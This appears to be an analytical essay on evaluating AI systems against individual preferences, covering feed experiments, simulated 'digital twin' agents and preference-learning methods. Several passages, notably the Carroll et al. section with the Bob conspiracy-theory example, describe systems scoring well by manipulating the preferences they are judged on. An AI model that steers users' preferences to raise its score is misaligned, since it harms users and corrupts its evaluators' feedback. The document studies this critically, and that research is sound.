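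Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had also changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts still filled their feeds after it was switched off. This supports the suspicion that the algorithm had already influenced Milli's chronological baseline.

These results don't show that people's deeper values changed, and the experiment found no detectable effect on which party they supported. But suppose an evaluator asks a user after seven weeks whether her feed covers the issues she cares about. If the feed has made her care more about crime and shows her more posts about crime, her answer will be more favourable than it would have been at the start.

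A feed can also be designed to change attitudes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports an experiment in which 9,386 people used either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, one alternative replaced political posts with posts that the researchers expected to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

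On average, the alternatives reduced the study's index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Users also reported more negative experiences. The researchers scored the feeds on a goal they had chosen for society, so success on their index does not mean that users got the feeds they wanted.

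### Three sets of preferences and three verdicts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function. In this model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. Anyone scoring the system must therefore choose which θ's reward function to apply at each step.

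In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates them and rates each showing −100. After one showing he becomes a believer, and from then on he rates each showing +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the scores for a system that shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Whose preferences judge it | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
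|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences, throughout | −100 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | −100 | 0 | +800 |
| Bob's final preferences, throughout | +100 | +200 | +1,000 |

The system always rates badly by Bob's initial preferences and well by his final ones. By his current preferences, it rates badly after one step, neutral after two, and well from the third step on, because the gains after Bob has changed make up for the early loss.

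Carroll and colleagues argue that this choice is already implicit in existing systems. A feed designed to maximize total clicks over time comes closest to using current preferences, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Chatbot training with RLHF comes closest to using final preferences, because people judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

Initial preferences look safe here only because Bob starts out sceptical. If he started out as a believer, the same rule would reward the system for keeping him one, and even for winning him back if he began to have doubts. The rule can also leave people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system scored by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

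We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons that he dreads at first and comes to love. If the ratings were the same, the table would be identical, but many people would now favor the later Bob's preferences. The two cases differ in how he changed and whether he was misled, which the reward functions do not record.

Shortening the system's planning horizon helps only sometimes. With the current-preference score, a system that plans one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses users' trust in the platform later, so a system with a short horizon will use it, while one with a long horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

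They compared eight ways of scoring a system. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, which allows for natural change but gives the system no credit for helping her develop better ones. The most cautious requires the system to do at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. That would rule out ever showing Bob a conspiracy theory, but also the piano lessons. Each of the eight either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing useful.

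### Limits on changing people

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will influence preferences and proposes constraints on how they do it. Three of its five constraints bear directly on feeds:

- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay within a set distance of what they would have been under some baseline.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person does not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
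- **Epistemic integrity:** the system does not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.

The other two limit conflict between her short-term wants and long-term values, and preserve her options when the system is unsure what she wants.

The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone would allow the system to convert Bob, because he has no regrets afterward, but epistemic integrity would rule this out because his beliefs become less accurate. However, if a feed gave Mara a taste for outrage using only true stories, and she never regretted it, only a limit on influence itself would rule that out.

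To set that limit, the proposal measures the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, adds up the gaps over time, and caps both the total and each single gap. Suppose Mara's liking for short videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.30 under the baseline but rises to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 over three months with the feed. The gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 add up to 0.30. If her liking then stays at 0.45, each further month still adds 0.15 to the total. Any lasting change, even a welcome one, will therefore exceed the cap on the total if the period is long enough.

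The cap on each gap limits only how far preferences have moved from the baseline, although it is meant to limit how fast they change. With a cap of 0.20, the feed could push Mara from 0.30 to 0.50 in the first month. Comparing each gap with the previous month's would come closer to measuring speed.

An evaluator could estimate the gaps by randomly assigning some users to a baseline feed, as the experiment on X did. The result would depend on the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* does not specify which one to use. A chronological feed is easy to provide, but for long-standing users it includes posts from accounts the algorithm led them to follow. New users would allow a cleaner comparison if researchers could recruit them before the algorithm chose their first posts.

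## Models of one person, scored against that person's own consistency

The chatbot ratings and the feed experiments relied on what people said they wanted, but people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later. Even a good model of a person will therefore fail to predict some of their answers. Ellis and Huang's AI agent predicted 74% of people's lottery choices, which is excellent if those people would repeat only 75% of their own choices but mediocre if they would repeat 95%. Researchers can measure this consistency by asking each person the same questions twice.

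### Two hours of interview and two rounds of questions

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to imitate 1,052 people in the United States:

1. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours about their life, work, health and political views. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.
2. Each person then filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.
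3. Two weeks later, each person did all of this again except the interview.
4. The researchers gave GPT-4o each transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions.

The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The agents gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, while random guessing would have matched 27%. In the second round, people repeated 81.25% of their own first answers. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

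normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with herself = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85.

Agents that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

### What the division corrects

Some people are harder to predict because they answer the same questions less consistently. Suppose an agent matches 72% of Mara's answers and 63% of her sister's, while Mara repeats 90% of her own answers and her sister repeats 70%. Dividing each person's match rate by her repeat rate gives normalised scores of 0.80 for Mara and 0.90 for her sister, so the agent did better with the sister once we allow for her inconsistency. The same applies to groups. In a 2026 revision of the study, the agents were least accurate for people with the least education and the lowest incomes, but these people's answers also changed the most between rounds.

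A good model can score above 1.0, just as a reward model that always picks the majority's choice can match people more often than they match one another. If Mara gives her settled answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, her answers in two rounds agree only 82% of the time, so a model that always predicts her settled answer scores 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The agents scored 1.05 on whether the person's mother had worked for pay while the person was growing up, a question the interviewer had already asked in nearly the same words. For the revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, and the GPT-4o agents' overall score fell to 0.83.

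### What the division hides

A person's choices can be consistent without reflecting their true preferences. If Mara takes the cake in both rounds because the canteen displays it at the front, her choices are consistent, and an agent that predicts cake gets full marks.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset that illustrates this problem. In it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three rounds, then answered 88 of them again in a fourth. The repeated questions included classic experiments on bias, in which some people see a choice described in terms of gains and others see the same choice described in terms of losses. The wording affected answers in both the original and repeated rounds. But each person saw the same wording both times, so an answer that depended on the wording could still count as consistent. Switching the wording for some people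 in the last round would have shown how many answers depended on it.

The opposite error occurs when someone changes her mind for a good reason. If Mara reads about the death penalty between rounds and changes her opinion, her consistency falls and the agent's normalised score rises. An agent that matches 70% of her first answers scores 0.88 if she repeats 80% of them and 0.93 if she repeats only 75%, although its predictions are the same in both cases.

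Real changes of opinion probably matter little for the survey questions over two weeks, though they would matter more over a year. Park and colleagues compared 131 of the questions with earlier estimates of reliability that separate careless answers from real changes of opinion. If many people had changed their minds, the correlation between the two rounds would have been below those estimates. It was higher, at 0.81 against 0.73, possibly because some people remembered their first answers.

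The pattern of changed answers can help distinguish noise from a change of mind. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates some people whose answers vary mainly when two options are almost equally good, and others whose underlying values vary. If Mara reverses her answers only on close calls, the reversals are probably noise. If she reverses several strong preferences in the same direction, she has probably changed her mind, and an evaluator can ask her why.

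### Newer agents and simple baselines

For the revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested them on the 150 remaining questions. Some agents received the person's other survey answers instead of the interview, or both together. The last column gives the share of the gap between the demographic agents and the person's own consistency that each agent closed:

(agent − demographic agent) / (person − demographic agent).

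For the interview agents, this is (69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 47%.

| Information the agent received | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | −4% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 46% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 47% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
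| None (the person, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The normalised figures are averages of each person's own ratio, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the averages.

A normalised accuracy of 0.88 is less impressive than it seems, because predictions can score high without using any information about the individual. On 132 of these questions, predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 57.2% of answers, while people repeated 78.8% of their own, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.73.

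The interview also helped more with facts than with opinions. On questions about facts and behaviour, the interview agents matched 80% of people's answers and the demographic agents 65%, while people repeated 85% of their own answers. On political attitudes and voting, the corresponding figures were 67%, 62% and 78%. The interview therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency for facts, but less than a third for politics. The political questions are closer to what an evaluator of preferences wants to know.

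A conventional machine-learning classifier did as well as the best agents. It matched 72.6% of the person's answers when it was trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question and given the person's remaining survey answers and demographic details. With only 200 other participants, it matched 69.8%, about the same as the interview agents. Unlike the classifier, the language model can predict answers to a question nobody has answered before.

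Results on the Twin-2K-500 dataset are less encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.72 for agents built from this dataset, or 0.88 after normalisation. These figures are not directly comparable with Park's because the dataset's scoring gives partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, a prediction two points off scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, and predicting the midpoint always scores at least 0.5.

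*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested agents built from the full set of survey answers on new studies. The agents were modestly more accurate than a model given no information about the person, but not significantly more accurate than one given only 14 demographic facts. The stronger demographic baseline, which included income, religion and employment, may explain part of the difference from Park's results. The new studies may also have depended less on facts that people had already revealed.

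### Right about the average, wrong about the person

A model can predict a group's average preference accurately while predicting individual preferences poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer cake to an apple. A model that predicts cake for 60 people picked at random and an apple for the rest gets the average exactly right but is expected to match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. Predicting cake for everyone would match 60% of individuals, but it would put the share who prefer cake at 100% instead of 60%.

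The revised study found a similar contrast. The published 2022 General Social Survey was closer to the participants' overall distribution of answers than any of the agents were. On average, 7.1% of the survey's answers to a question would have to change to match the participants' distribution, compared with 10.6% for the best agents. But those agents matched 71.8% of individual participants' answers, while the survey's most common answer to each question matched 56.3%. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the agents' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of 164 outcomes.

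Predicting the results of experiments is also a test of averages. In 2024, effect sizes among Park's agents correlated at 0.98 with those among people across five experiments, but the correlation fell to 0.68 after the researchers corrected the figures for one experiment. It was 0.91 for the newer interview agents, though with only five experiments, the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.99. These agents also typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. Someone who used them to plan the four experiments with clear effects would have recruited 3 to 20 people per group, but detecting the real effects takes 21 to 145.

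Of these tests, the economic games come closest to measuring preferences, because people's choices affected how much money they received. The original study reported a normalised correlation of 0.66 for the games. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes two measures, and the difference between them helps in interpreting this figure. A *profile correlation* compares one person's pattern of answers across several questions with the agent's pattern. An *item-level correlation* compares different people's answers to the same question with their agents' answers.

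The 0.66 comes from profile correlations. If most people hand over more money in one game than in another, an agent that reproduces this pattern gets a high profile correlation for nearly everyone. With Claude Opus 5.5, the demographic agents had a higher average profile correlation than the interview agents, 0.56 against 0.48. Within each game, the item-level correlation between the interview agents' choices and people's choices averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own two rounds. The interview agents therefore barely predicted who was more generous than whom.

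### When stated preferences do not settle the choice

All these tests require the agent to make a prediction, even if it has little information about the person. An agent that shops or books travel for someone can also ask her what she prefers.

Suppose Mara ranks four activities for a weekend away, from best to worst: a concert, a boat trip, a museum and a market. Her agent has to choose between a package with the concert and the market and one with the boat trip and the museum. The ranking does not determine which package she prefers. If the activities are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 to her, the concert package is worth 11 and the boat package 17. If they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the concert package is still worth 11 but the boat package is worth only 5. If both possibilities are equally likely, either package is worth 11 on average, and the agent risks a regret of 6 whichever it picks. Asking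 her first raises the average to 14, so the question is worth 3 points, minus the effort of answering it.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models detect such cases. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B sets of preferences, and asked each type of question with and without enough information in the preferences to determine the answer. An undetermined question might ask where an item comes in someone's ranking when the ranking omits that item. Each model received 30 questions of each type. For undetermined questions, the only correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

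The models did much worse on the undetermined questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. They did best when an item was missing from a list, and worst when they had to infer that no answer followed from the information given. Some responses included the assumption they relied on, but counting those as correct hardly changed the gap.

On choices like Mara's two packages, all four models nearly always picked the package with the single best item, even when that package had only one item and the other had 20. They usually didn't mention that this choice rested on an assumption. People may sometimes choose this way, but the stated preferences did not imply it.

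A model can also answer too often that a preference is undetermined. In another test, models received a list of comparisons and had to judge whether one item was preferred to another. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, then she prefers a to c, but finding such a chain in a long list takes work. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching and answered that two items could not be compared, even when a chain existed, so they scored well on undetermined pairs but poorly on determined ones. Claude and Gemini tended to give a definite answer even when no chain existed, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat.

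Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option improved results on some tasks. On the lists of comparisons, it helped Gemini recognise undetermined pairs but led Claude to choose that option even when the answer was determined. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator needs both determined and undetermined questions to find out, because an agent that always asked the person would get a perfect score on undetermined questions alone.

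### Assuming that preferences add up

An agent can fill gaps in someone's preferences by assuming a formula, usually a linear one such as a weighted average of the features' scores. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study what happens when the assumed formula is wrong. They assume only that preferences are *monotone*, meaning that a better score on one feature never makes an option worse overall.

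For some monotone preferences, predictions from the best linear model are provably about as inaccurate as random guesses. A model that gives each feature its own curve and adds the results can also produce a ranking about as bad as chance. A linear model can even reverse the order of importance of two features if the data cover some combinations of scores much more thoroughly than others.

A small example shows how both errors can occur. Suppose a flat's value to Mara is the lower of its rent score and 0.5 + 0.5 × its commute score. Rent matters more to her, because a rent she can't afford makes a flat worthless, while a terrible commute at most halves the value of an otherwise perfect one. Her agent learns from flats A to C, which are all cheap.

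| Flat | Rent score | Commute score | Value to Mara | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D (new) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The formula 0.5 + 0.5 × commute score fits the first three flats perfectly. It gives rent no weight, so the agent ranks D first, and Mara's regret is 0.7. A retest on only the same three flats would not reveal the problem. Monotonicity alone doesn't determine where D belongs, because D is better than the others on commuting and worse on rent, so an agent that assumed only monotonicity would have a reason to ask Mara.

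Real preferences are often non-linear. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose preferences differed greatly from the form the learning program assumed, and found that carefully chosen questions worked no better than random ones.

Kitch and Shah's own method fits a monotone function to the data, with a penalty for departing from linearity. It sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. They prove that the method can eventually learn any monotone preferences, and that it does nearly as well as linear regression when preferences really are linear. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, it cut the reducible error, meaning the part a better model could remove, by up to 69%. Predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly, because most of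 the remaining error was noise. The assumption of monotonicity can also be wrong, since Mara may want a flat that is neither too small nor too large.

Their method also learns the shared preferences of a group, which can conflict with modelling one person. They applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, an AI conference, where reviewers score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and then give an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the three scores the way the group typically does. A reviewer's departure from the group may be a bias for the conference to remove, but the same kind of departure may be the preference that an agent acting for Mara is supposed to learn.

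### Reporting a score for one person

Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases for Mara, and she makes the same choices herself on two occasions. A separate test has 20 choices that her stated preferences settle and 20 that they do not. An evaluator could report these invented results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mara repeats her own choice | 85 of 100 |
| The agent matches her first choice | 76 of 100 |
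| The most popular option matches her first choice | 64 of 100 |
| What she would pay to reverse the agent's 24 mismatches | $0.50 each for 20, $60 each for 4 |
| The agent asks when her preferences do not settle the choice | 9 of 20 |
| The agent asks when they do | 3 of 20 |

The normalised accuracy is 76/85, or 0.89, but the agent closed only 12/21, or 57%, of the gap between the most popular option's score and Mara's own consistency. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either figure. It also helps to report how far apart the two occasions were and whether the wording or display changed between them.

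The payments measure how much the mismatches matter. They total $250, and four purchases account for $240 of that. If Mara would pay only 40 cents on average to reverse each of her own 15 changes of mind, those changes are mostly close calls, unlike the agent's worst mistakes.

An agent can decide when to ask by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by the cost of the mistake. A 25% chance of a $60 mistake costs $15 on average and justifies a question, while a 50% chance of a 50-cent mistake usually doesn't. To use this rule, the agent must estimate its own errors realistically. Park and colleagues found that their interview agents' stated probabilities were well calibrated on survey questions, but they may not be for purchases. If the agent had asked Mara about only the four expensive purchases, its accuracy would have risen from 76% to 80%, and her loss would have fallen from $250 to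 $10.
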